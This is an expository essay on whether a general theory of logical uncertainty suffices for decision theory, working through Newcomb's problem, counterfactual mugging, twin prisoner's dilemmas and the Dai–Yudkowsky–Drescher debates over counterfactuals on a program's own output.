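# Can a general theory of logical uncertainty tell an agent what correlated computations will output?

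## Uncertainty about computations, and why one program's output is evidence about another's

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. Someone who understands arithmetic has all the information needed to work out 123 × 456, but doesn't know the answer until they do the multiplication. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, has to deal with this kind of uncertainty when the agent is a program that others copy or predict. The agent may then want to know what another computation will output, and its own output may be the best evidence. Since 2009 researchers have argued about whether a good general theory of logical uncertainty would be enough for such an agent.

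In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagined two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456. Suppose an engineer has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication. She doesn't know what either display will show, but she is certain that they will agree. If a colleague tells her that the Mars display reads 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus display does too, and she can do so before light could travel from one planet to the other.

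Correlation at a distance is ordinary. If someone on Earth mails copies of one letter to Mars and Venus, whoever opens the Mars envelope learns what is in the Venus one. But a person who watched the envelopes being filled learns nothing from opening either, because she already knows the common cause. Statisticians say that knowing the cause "screens off" each envelope from the other. The engineer also knows all the physical causes, so by the same rule the two displays should be independent for her, but they aren't.

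In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) turned this into bets. The calculators are now in Mongolia and on Neptune, the problem is 678 × 987, and a trustworthy source has told the engineer that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She would happily pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and the same for a ticket worth $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But she wouldn't pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $100 if both results appear. If she thought the displays were independent, she would give that combination a probability of 25% and value the ticket at $25. She would pay $2 for a ticket that returns $2.10 if at least one of these results appears, because exactly one must, barring a calculator error.

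The reasoner doesn't know everything her own beliefs imply. A "computation" here means a program together with its input, so 678 × 987 is a computation with one output, while multiplication is an algorithm with many. Two computations are correlated for a reasoner if she knows neither output and learning one would change the probability she gives to the other. They are therefore not correlated for a colleague who has already done the multiplication.

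### Why ordinary probability theory has no room for this

Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows how strict this assumption is. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. In standard logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone who obeys them must therefore be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ a probability of 0. The laws therefore rule out a probability of about 10%, which is the sensible answer for someone who hasn't computed the digit.

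Other parts of the theory depend on the assumption, so one can't simply delete it. To judge how evidence bears on a hypothesis, a Bayesian needs the probability of that evidence given the hypothesis, and she can't have that without knowing what the hypothesis implies. One repair, which Garrabrant and colleagues associate with the philosopher Ian Hacking among others, is to enforce the inequality between A and B only after someone has proved that A implies B. That removes the contradiction, but it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when the engineer needs them. Garrabrant and colleagues propose the logical inductor, a computable process whose probabilities no efficient trading strategy can exploit without limit.

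Yudkowsky answers the objection that a probability for 678 × 987 makes no sense because the product is a fixed number, not a random one. He imagines offering someone two gambles. In one, she is shot if the product is 669,186. In the other, she is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't worked out the product would choose the first gamble, and enough choices of this kind would pin down a number close to 50% that behaves much like a probability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz cautions in a 2026 post that "credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes people giving a mathematical truth a credence below 1. We observe them saying they don't know the 12th digit of π, or blundering at chess. The choice between gambles is also indirect evidence of this kind, which is the kind that matters for decision theory.

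### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between copies

The correlation matters for an agent's choice when one of the two computations is the agent's own. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which such predictions have been right 99% of the time.

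Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so she expects $990,000. Given that she takes both, she expects only $11,000, so she takes one. Under causal decision theory, she chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. She then takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can change whether the million is there, and either way taking both leaves her $1,000 better off.

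The two camps disagree about the meaning of "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Robert Stalnaker, in a 1972 letter, suggested replacing the probability of a full box *given* one-boxing with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to take one box, the box would be full". Her act has no causal influence on the prediction, so this is just the probability that the box is full, which is the same for either choice.

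Winning the million doesn't settle the matter in favour of the evidential rule, because there are cases that seem to embarrass it. Suppose that an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and that smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent who enjoys smoking abstains anyway, since to learn that she smokes would be bad news about her arteries. (Some evidential theorists deny that their rule has this result.)

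The same dispute arises in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, a case more like that of the calculators. The copies receive the same input and have no contact with each other. Each either cooperates or defects, and each cares only about its own payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **The agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

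Let p be the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects. The expected payoffs are then

cooperate: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

defect: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

and cooperation is better exactly when 2p > 1 + 2q, that is, when p − q > 1/2. For perfect copies p is 1 and q is 0, and the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The copying needn't be perfect: with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, cooperation still wins by 1.8 to 1.6. A partner who is merely nice is another matter. If the other cooperates nine times in ten whatever the agent does, p − q is zero and defection wins by 2.8 to 1.8. What counts is how far the agent's output moves the probability of the other's.

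Lewis had already derived a general form of this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He argues that the prediction in Newcomb's problem is inessential. Any process that could have served as a prediction will do, and the best is a replica of the agent facing a replica of the choice. If r is the sure gain from defecting divided by the gain from the other's cooperation, the two rules recommend different choices once the average reliability of the replica exceeds (1 + r)/2. In the table r is 1/2, so the replica must be right more than three times in four, which is the same condition as p − q > 1/2. With a thousand dollars against a million, the threshold drops to 50.05%. Lewis himself would have defected however alike the prisoners were, because a causal theorist sets p equal to q, so p − q is zero and cannot exceed the threshold.

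Dissatisfaction with both rules led to two further theories. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it implements, using a causal diagram in which every other instance of that computation depends on the same output. Functional decision theory is its successor. An agent following either theory cooperates with its copy and takes one box, because the copy's choice and the predictor's prediction both depend on the output of the agent's computation. It also smokes, because whether it has the lesion does not depend on that output.

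Updateless decision theory grew out of a post by Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent chooses the output that is best by its prior probabilities, without first updating on what it has observed. In later versions it chooses a whole policy, which the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes as a mapping from observations to actions. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large one only for agents who would leave the $1,000 in the other box on seeing the million. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, so the predictor rarely fills the large box for her. An agent that evaluates policies by its prior leaves the $1,000 and usually gets the million.

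### Prediction and supposition

A deterministic program has only one output on a fixed input, so in the calculation for the copies, only one of p and q is conditional on something that happens. Suppose the agent's program returns "defect". Then q concerns a case that occurs, while p concerns what the other copy does if the program returns "cooperate" on the same input, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not equaling 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their agent therefore has to reason from premises that contradict logic. An agent with ten available actions has to work out what would follow from each of ten outputs, and for nine of them, the claim that the program returns that output is mathematically false.

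The agent can predict what the other program will output, or it can suppose that it outputs *a* itself and work out what the other program would output in that case. Supposition has to be done for every *a* the agent might choose.

The engineer can check her predictions by stating her probabilities and waiting for the displays to light up. Over many such bets, a bad method will lose money to a good one. But she can never observe what the Venus calculator would have shown if 123 × 456 had equaled 56,086. Two methods could therefore give the same predictions for every output that is ever observed and still differ on what follows from an output that never occurs. An agent couldn't tell from their track records in prediction, however long, which method to use for making decisions.

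Evidence can also lead an agent away from the answer it needs. Suppose the engineer has done the multiplication and then hears that Mars is showing 56,086. She should conclude that the Mars machine is faulty and still expect 56,088 on Venus. That is a good prediction, but it doesn't tell her what both machines would show if the product itself were different. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example, in which an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. *Given* that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if, contrary to fact, she *were* to pick up the $1, she would be poorer.

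Logic alone doesn't fill the gap, because in classical logic a false statement implies everything. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of a bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd. One of the two parities is false, so it implies that the bettor wins a billion dollars. Since she gives that parity a probability of one half, by this reasoning she ought to value the bet at half a billion dollars or more. Stalnaker's account of conditionals has the same problem, because it counts "if A were so, B would be so" as true whenever A holds in no possible world. If the agent's program in fact defects, it cooperates in no possible world, so "if it cooperated, its copy would cooperate" and "if it cooperated, its copy would defect" are both true.

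Yudkowsky and Soares found that an agent can't avoid false premises by asking what would happen if it ran a different program. The predictor has modelled the program that the agent actually runs, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor's model of that program giving an output that the program doesn't give.

The gap is arguably smaller than it looks, because an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know which of its suppositions are false. Before she does the multiplication, the engineer can correctly say that if Mars shows 56,086 then so will Venus, even though the product is not 56,086. Her ordinary conditional probabilities link the two machines, so she needs no special theory of impossible arithmetic. Dai's 2009 proposal relies entirely on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to give the likely consequences of each output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of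 a satisfactory account is their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

The comparison is fair as long as the agent is as uncertain about its own output as mathematicians are about the twin prime conjecture. It is less clearly fair if the agent can read its own source code, or has faced the same choice many times and has a good idea of what it will do. Suppose an agent has a theory of logical uncertainty that gives excellent probabilities for the outputs of programs it hasn't run. Can it use those probabilities alone to work out what other programs would output if its own output were *a*, including when its output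 is not *a*, or does it need a further rule for reasoning from outputs that its program doesn't have?

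## The view that general mathematical reasoning is enough

Wei Dai argues that the agent needs no separate theory of which computations depend on which. If the universe is a program, or some other mathematical object, that contains the agent's program, then all the consequences of the agent's output are mathematical consequences, including the money in the box and the copy's choice. An agent with good beliefs about mathematical consequences in general would therefore already have the beliefs it needs.

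### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S with access to its own source code. S receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return a string Y. Saying "run S" doesn't settle which Y to return, because Dai is trying to work out what S should be.

Dai starts with the consequences that are easiest to trace. Suppose a program P calls the agent's program, S, as a subroutine with input X. If S returns Y, then P receives Y, and anyone who knows the rest of P can trace how this affects its run. Now suppose P instead calls a different program, S′, which always gives the same output as S. P no longer calls the agent, but what it receives still depends on what S returns. The link can also be partial. S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. Dai calls these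 effects logical consequences, and his agent takes them into account just as it does effects on programs that call it directly.

The physical universe is one more program with S somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which program that is, its designers give it a list of programs P1, P2, P3, … that it cares about, and a utility function over their execution histories. An execution history is a record of everything a program does. The utility function assigns a number to each list ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where each Ei is a history of Pi. If the agent's preferences about one universe don't depend on what happens in another, the designers can instead use a probability for each universe and a utility for each history.

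When S receives X, it goes through four steps:

1. It takes a candidate output Y.
2. It looks inside the world programs and uses its "mathematical intuition" to form a probability distribution over lists of execution histories, supposing that S returns Y on input X.
3. It multiplies the utility of each list by its probability and adds up the results.
4. It does the same for every other candidate and returns the output with the highest total.

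In symbols, S returns the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E) U(E), where E is a list of histories and P_Y is the distribution for output Y. Every step except the second is arithmetic. Dai says that handling mathematical uncertainty is an open problem, so he assumes a subroutine that does it. He also calls expected utility a placeholder here, since nobody has shown that it is the right way to act under mathematical uncertainty.

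The formal version requires little of this subroutine. In *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister defines it as a function M(X, Y, E) with non-negative values that sum to 1 over all E for each X and Y, and adds no other conditions. M can have full access to the source code of the world programs, as Dai generally supposes, but it doesn't have to. The distribution for one output needn't be consistent with the distribution for another. A module that gave the same distribution whatever S returned would satisfy the definition, and an agent using it would be indifferent between all its options.

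Dai's later version, UDT1.1, replaces the output with a policy f. The module becomes M(f, E), and the agent finds the best f before it looks at its input, then returns f(X). Suppose that one copy of S sees "1", another sees "2", and they earn $10 each if one returns A and the other returns B. In the first version, the copy that sees "1" relies on the module to estimate what S returns on "2" if it returns A on "1". UDT1.1 instead compares four policies. Two of them earn the money, and copies that break ties in the same way will pick the same one. The module no longer has to estimate how S's outputs on different inputs are related, because f specifies all of them. It still has to estimate what a predictor, or a program that merely resembles S, will do if S follows f.

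### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. When the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on the result sees only a loss of $100 and refuses, although before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

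*Towards a New Decision Theory* represents this as a world program that runs once for each side of the coin. The agent's balance starts at $100. The heads run calls S and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". The tails run calls a routine named Omega_Predict instead of S. This routine predicts what S would return on heads, and the run adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Utility equals the balance, and each run is weighted one half.

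Let a be the probability that the module gives to a prediction of "give $100" if S pays, and b the probability it gives to the same prediction if S refuses. The expected utilities are then

pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a

refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b

and paying is better exactly when a − b > 0.01. If a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, the agent expects $5,000 from paying and $150 from refusing. A very poor predictor is enough: with a = 0.52 and b = 0.50, paying still wins by $2,650 to $2,600. But if the module gives 0.99 in both cases, refusing wins by $50, and it would win by the same $50 whatever the shared number was. As with the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, only the difference matters, and the module has to supply it. All Dai says about how is that the agent needs to look inside Omega_Predict and try to work out how accurate it is.

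The module also determines whether the agent considers the tails run. Dai's algorithm has no step for updating on observations. Instead, S can ignore any world program that never calls it with input X and is logically independent of what it returns, because such a program adds the same amount to every total. The tails run never calls S. If the module also treated Omega_Predict as logically independent of what S returns, S would ignore that run and refuse to pay, just like an agent that updates.

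The same procedure also produces ordinary learning. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws one ball at a time. Before each draw, S states a probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. S has no instruction to use Bayes's rule. It looks for the outputs with the best average score over all 10! orders of drawing, and these are the proportions of red among the remaining balls: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. This is a strong point in Dai's favour because, given a good module, a single maximisation handles both evidence and predictors, and nobody has to decide in advance which kind of link is involved.

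The module would need to be very good, though. In the comments on the same post, Dai imagined two people who each design an AI. The two AIs later play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. He thought the designers' decisions were logically independent, so each designer would want an AI that defects. He added that if everyone else's AI cooperated, a designer whose brain lesion made him build a defector would take all their money. Yudkowsky replied that the decisions were physically independent but logically very dependent, because both designers were working out what a smart designer would do. He said Dai was relying on the dependence he denied when he applied one argument to both designers. In terms of the earlier payoff table, they disagreed about whether p − q is above 1/2. Dai's algorithm can use either answer, so it can't settle the disagreement, but a better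 theory of logical uncertainty might.

### Whether a causal graph adds anything

In timeless decision theory, the agent first finds out which other computations depend on its own, then sets its output in a causal graph and follows the arrows. The AI researcher Gary Drescher questioned this two-step method in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), after finding a case in which the theory seems to let an agent control a digit of π. A general solver for mathematical counterfactuals could work out what would be true if the agent's computation returned "one box". Drescher suggested giving such a solver the whole problem, instead of using it only to find links between computations and leaving the rest to the graph. In Newcomb's problem, the solver would work out directly whether one-boxing entails that the million is there and do the same for two-boxing, and the agent would pick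 the better result.

Dai answered that this was basically what he had already done. Later, looking back on the discussion, he wrote that he still didn't see why timeless decision theory needed the extra machinery, when a general module "seems both necessary and sufficient". It seems necessary because drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to another one requires knowing whether the second depends on the first, which is already a mathematical question. It seems sufficient because the physical links in the graph are facts about how the world program runs, so a solver that can handle the world program can handle them too.

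Yudkowsky conceded that the causal graph might be unnecessary if an agent could literally run all of reality outside itself as a program. He doubted that a real agent could do so, because its own transistors exert a gravitational pull on everything else, and it can't know what state they will be in before it has finished computing. But he told Dai that a non-causal formalism for pure logical uncertainty would be very interesting if it did the same job as the causal graph.

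I think the argument succeeds against the graph, but it doesn't yet show that a theory of logical uncertainty is enough, because its module solves mathematical *counterfactuals*. Drescher only said what would follow if someone had such a module, and he doubted that mathematical counterfactuals were coherent in general. A theory of logical uncertainty supplies only probabilities, and Dai still needed a way to get from those to the distributions P_Y.

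### Conditioning on a statement about source code

Dai later proposed doing this with ordinary conditional probability. The agent's choice becomes a logical statement of the form "source code X outputs policy Y", where X now stands for the agent's own code. The agent has one probability distribution over logical statements, including statements about how the world programs run, and it evaluates a policy by conditioning on the statement that its code outputs that policy. Dai said that logical uncertainty was needed just to define what conditioning on an action means. He thought the alternative, making "I" a basic element of the agent's ontology, would run into all kinds of problems.

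The module then has a definition:

M(Y, E) = P(E and the code outputs Y) / P(the code outputs Y)

Suppose that in counterfactual mugging a theory of logical uncertainty gives these probabilities:

| | Omega predicts "pay" | Omega predicts "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| **The code pays** | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| **The code refuses** | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The agent thinks it will probably refuse, since the bottom row adds up to 0.70. But a is 0.27/0.30, or 0.9, and b is 0.07/0.70, or 0.1. The agent therefore expects $4,550 from paying and $600 from refusing, so it pays. The calculation uses no special theory of counterfactuals. The agent hasn't ruled out either output, so it conditions only on things it considers possible. The distributions for different outputs, weighted by the probability of each output, must also now average to the agent's overall beliefs, which wasn't required in 2009. Here 0.3 × 0.9 +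 0.7 × 0.1 gives 0.34, the total probability that Omega predicts "pay".

This is the version of the view on which a general theory of logical uncertainty would be all the agent needs. But the formula divides by zero if the agent is certain that it won't output Y.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has defended the use of conditional probabilities in decision theory more broadly. In *EDT vs CDT* (2018), he gave a basic argument for the evidential rule and answered the most common objections. In a follow-up, *EDT vs CDT 2*, he took up an important argument for the causal rule that he had left out: an evidential agent may have to condition on something impossible.

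Christiano also thinks that choosing a decision theory involves two separate choices: whether to evaluate acts causally or evidentially, and whether to update on observations first. He therefore considers it a mistake to place causal, evidential and updateless decision theory on one line. An ordinary evidential agent that has observed o picks the action a with the highest E[U | o, a]. An evidential agent that doesn't update picks the policy f with the highest E[U | the code outputs f], which is Dai's later proposal. Someone could therefore agree with Dai about conditioning and still refuse to pay Omega after seeing heads.

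Some of the support for this approach comes from a lack of alternatives. Abram Demski spent years developing the idea that causal and evidential reasoning coincide when done properly. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he wrote that this was the only coherent framework he had any confidence in, mainly because there were so few other proposals for handling logical counterfactuals. He later added a note that he no longer endorsed the direction the post advocates.

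### Supposing that the agent takes the worse action

Drescher raised a worry about a very easy decision. An agent can choose any action from A1 to An, with n at least 7, and it knows that action Ai is worth exactly i. To evaluate A6, it supposes that it chooses A6. It also knows that it maximises utility and that A7 is worth 7. It follows that A6 is worth at least 7. A module that is good at general mathematical reasoning should easily find this argument, and could find a similar one for any other action.

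Dai first replied that S isn't programmed to think that way. To evaluate A6, it would run the world program with "return A6" in place of S and get a utility of 6. After doing the same for the other actions, it would return An. In an edit, he added that this assumes the mathematical intuition module works by that kind of substitution.

Yudkowsky thought the difficulty was real. If the agent chose, forgot its choice, and then heard from a trustworthy source that it had picked A6, it would be right to conclude that A6 had come out best. It must not draw that conclusion while only considering A6. As with the $1 and $100 bills, what follows from learning of a choice differs from what would follow if the agent made it. Yudkowsky wanted the theory to include causal graphs to distinguish the two.

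Dai's second reply went further, saying that he *does* want the agent to assume that A6 has the higher expected utility when it predicts the consequences of A6. If a very similar agent is about to make the same decision, the first agent should predict that, if it chooses A6, the second will too. Once the prediction subroutine finishes, the assumption "pops off the stack", meaning that it is discarded like temporary data in a computer program. A separate routine then calculates the utility of the predicted outcome, and the utility of A6 is still 6. Someone asked why the agent would bother with the prediction if it already "knew" that A6 was best. Dai suspected the questioner of anthropomorphising the procedure, which has no step for skipping the prediction.

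Another participant suggested that the agent just keep its simulated self's beliefs separate from its own. Yudkowsky agreed that this might work, but said that someone would have to define exactly which inferences may carry over from one set of beliefs to the other.

Dai's second reply solves the problem as Drescher stated it, because each action's payoff is fixed in that version. It is less convincing when the agent is unsure what an action pays. Suppose A7 pays $7 for certain, while A6 pays $6 with probability 0.99 and $60 with probability 0.01. A6 is then worth $6.54, so the agent should choose A7. But if the module's predictions assume that the agent maximises utility, the choice of A6 might count as evidence that A6 pays $60, and raise the probability of $60 to 0.9 on the supposition that the agent chooses A6. The predicted value of A6 then rises to $54.60, and the agent takes it. Dropping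 the assumption before comparing utilities doesn't prevent this, because the assumption has already changed the predictions.

A defender of Dai can say that this module's reasoning is faulty. The agent can't find out what A6 pays before it chooses, so choosing A6 would be evidence that the agent had made a mistake, not that A6 pays $60. This seems right, but it means the module needs an accurate model of how the agent chooses, and the module's own estimates are part of that process. Agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities can have a similar problem, known as a spurious proof.

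### Two ways to write the same world

Drescher's other objection is about the world programs themselves. Dai had modelled Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes as a program P, in which the predictor examines S and the chooser is also S. Drescher wrote a second program, P1, in which the predictor examines a constant S1 instead. S1 gives the same outputs as S, but it appears in the program as a separate item. The table shows what each program pays, depending on what S returns when it sees the million. (If the large box is empty, S takes both.)

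| S returns | P | P1, if S1 one-boxes | P1, if S1 two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One box** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **Both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that uses P takes one box. An agent that uses P1 and treats S1 as fixed takes both, because this never pays less and sometimes pays $1,000 more. Yet both programs pay $1,000,000 if S and S1 both one-box and $1,000 if they both two-box, so they give the same results for everything that actually happens. They differ only in what would happen if S returned something other than what it does return. Drescher agreed that P is the right model and P1 the wrong one, but he wanted to know what principle justifies that choice. If a person has to choose P because they already believe that the prediction depends on the agent's choice, then they have already answered the main question that the decision theory was supposed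 to answer.

Dai replied that nobody would choose the program by hand for a real AI. Its designers would have it care about all possible world programs, and it would work out which ones it was in from its memories and observations, including whatever Omega had told it about the problem. Another participant argued that the world program is part of the problem, not the solution. On this view, if two translations of a problem give the same output for every combination of inputs, a decision theory should treat them alike, and if they don't, the problem is underspecified. Drescher disagreed, saying that the physical set-up is completely specified and leaves open only the consequences of choices the agent doesn't make, which a decision theory is supposed to supply.

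Drescher is right about an agent that evaluates outputs by substitution, as in Dai's first reply about A6. If the agent replaces each call to S with "return one box" and leaves S1 as it is, its decision depends on how the program happens to be written. An agent that conditions on S's output avoids this problem. If it knows that S and S1 always give the same output, it can infer that S1 one-boxes if S does, so P1, like P, pays $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Dai had allowed for this in 2009, when he counted effects on programs that call an equivalent S′ among the consequences of S's output. If the agent isn't sure that S1 is equivalent to S, it needs a probability that they agree, which a theory of logical uncertainty should provide. A causal theorist will still object that S1's output would have stayed the same if S had returned something else, and better estimates of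 conditional probabilities won't answer that objection.

Substitution prevents the agent from inferring that A6 must be the better action, but makes its choice depend on whether its world model contains P or P1. Conditioning gives the same answer for both programs, but lets the agent suppose an output and infer the reasons for it. Dai's view therefore needs a module that infers from "S returns one box" that S1 does the same, but doesn't infer from "S returns A6" that A6 pays $60. Both inferences are about what else is probably true given an output, and a defender of the view has to hope that a good enough theory of logical uncertainty will allow the first and rule out the second without a separate rule.

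## The view that dependence between computations needs a theory of its own

Yudkowsky holds that an agent can be good at drawing mathematical conclusions and still not know which computations depend on which, because inference can run against the direction of dependence. If earthquakes set off burglar alarms, someone who hears an alarm can infer an earthquake, and someone who feels an earthquake can infer an alarm. But a burglar who sets off the alarm doesn't cause an earthquake. Logic has no such direction, since "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A".

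Probabilities alone don't determine which way a dependence runs either. Suppose rain makes roads wet and wet roads cause accidents. The reversed chain, from accidents to wet roads to rain, can fit exactly the same probabilities. To predict what would happen if someone hosed down the road, a reasoner has to know which events cause which. In the standard method, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, arrows run from causes to effects. The reasoner cuts the arrows that lead into "wet road", sets it to true, and follows the arrows that lead out. Accidents become more likely, but the probability of rain doesn't change. Yudkowsky proposed performing this operation, known as surgery, on the output of a computation.

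### Giving the answer a node of its own

The displays on Mars and Venus are correlated even for an engineer who knows all their physical causes. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky concluded that a graph of those physical causes must be missing a common cause, or something that behaves like one. He added a node for the unknown answer to the sum, with an arrow from it to each display.

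Calculators that make mistakes show why such a node is attractive. Suppose three of them work on the same problem, and two show 17 while one shows 18. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 17. To put a number on this, suppose there are ten equally likely answers, and each machine errs independently 10% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. A machine then shows any particular wrong answer with probability 1/90. The probability of seeing 17, 17 and 18 is

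if the answer is 17: 0.9 × 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.009

if the answer is 18: 1/90 × 1/90 × 0.9 ≈ 0.00011

if it is any one of the other eight: (1/90)³ ≈ 0.0000014

Since the ten answers started out equally likely, 17 now has a probability of about 98.7%, and 18 about 1.2%. A fourth machine would show 17 with a probability of about 89%. The displays we have seen change the probability of each answer, and that changes what we should expect the next display to show, just as it would if the answer were a physical cause.

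Surgery on this graph also gives sensible results. If someone rewires the third machine to show 17, we learn nothing about what the fourth will show. If we suppose that the answer itself is 18, we expect every working machine to show 18.

Yudkowsky was fairly sure that his own brain used this graph, but not that the graph was correct. He thought a more principled graph might represent uncertainty about which calculation each faulty machine had performed. The 98.7% follows from Bayes's rule, and a reasoner with the same probabilities and no graph would get the same figure, so it isn't evidence for the arrows. The arrows matter only for working out what would happen if the answer were different.

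A timeless agent asks this about its own output. It chooses the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over outcomes O, and the box-arrow stands for surgery on the node for the computation's output. The agent first conditions on the known initial state of its own computation, which should screen off whatever outside influences shaped its decision. Surgery on the physical act would go wrong. In Newcomb's problem it makes the contents of the opaque box independent of what the agent does, so someone who takes both boxes would expect the million as often as the average player gets it. Surgery on the output changes the prediction along with the act.

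Yudkowsky said he had no general way to draw graphs for computations whose correlation is uncertain, or for computations that reason about others without simulating them. But he pointed out that causal decision theorists take their counterfactual probabilities as given, so even an incomplete method was progress.

### How an agent comes to control a digit of π

The agent has to know what counts as dependence before it can draw the arrows. Gary Drescher asked how to define it, and *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* records the answer. Let C be the agent's decision computation and D some other computation. D depends on C if supposing various outputs for C lets the agent infer something new about D's output, given the mathematics it knows so far. In the simplest case, each output of C that the agent hasn't ruled out determines D's output exactly. For other cases, Yudkowsky thought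 the agent might use probability distributions over D's output.

This defines dependence by inference, although the case for a separate theory was that the two differ. Drescher built an example in which they do, using Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A predictor has an infallible simulator, D, which outputs "true" if the agent would take only the large box on seeing $1 million in it. The predictor also picks an enormous number i at random and runs a module, E, which outputs "true" if the i-th digit of π is zero. The agent knows i but can't compute the digit, so it assigns a 10% probability to E outputting "true". The predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if exactly one of D and E outputs "true". An agent that finds the large box empty takes the $1,000 from the small box.

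| The agent's choice if it sees the million | The digit is zero (10%) | The digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| **One box** | large box empty, gets $1,000 | gets $1,000,000 |
| **Both boxes** | gets $1,001,000 | large box empty, gets $1,000 |

If the agent sees the million, it knows that exactly one of D and E is true. If C returns "one box", D is true, so E is false and the digit isn't zero. If C returns "both boxes", D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero. Each output of C determines the output of E, which is the clearest case of dependence under Yudkowsky's definition. A timeless agent therefore changes E whenever it changes C, and if it wants badly enough for the digit to be zero, it takes both boxes to make the digit zero.

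Drescher thought this was plainly wrong, since nobody has a choice about π. If many agents face this problem, each with its own i, the digit is zero for about 10% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. But 90% of the one-boxers get the million, compared with 10% of the two-boxers. Someone objected that every two-boxer who *sees* the million has a zero digit, and that this agent has already seen it. Drescher answered that the large box would probably have been empty if the agent were a two-boxer.

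Dai showed that his updateless agent gets this right. It compares ways of responding to the million by its prior, in which the digit has nothing to do with what it returns:

one box: 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,100

both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The value the agent places on a zero digit, however large, adds the same amount to both lines, so the agent takes one box. It needs no rule against controlling π, because its output and the digit become correlated only when it learns what is in the box. An agent that updated on the million first and then conditioned on taking both boxes would be certain of a zero digit. Good logical probabilities are therefore enough here only if the agent also evaluates its policy from before the observation. Dai's calculation also assumes a world program in which the prediction varies with the agent's output, an assumption Drescher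 questioned.

The same trap works with ordinary facts. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a stock-trading agent that gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay on receiving the message. Given the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays, expecting to lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But an agent with that policy gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses.

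### Separating mathematics from observation

Yudkowsky agreed that the example of the digit of π showed that part of his theory was unfinished. One of the two repairs he suggested was a complete directed graph of mathematics, showing which facts make which other facts true. Drescher asked what the arrows would mean if they weren't logical inferences, and what would stop them from forming loops.

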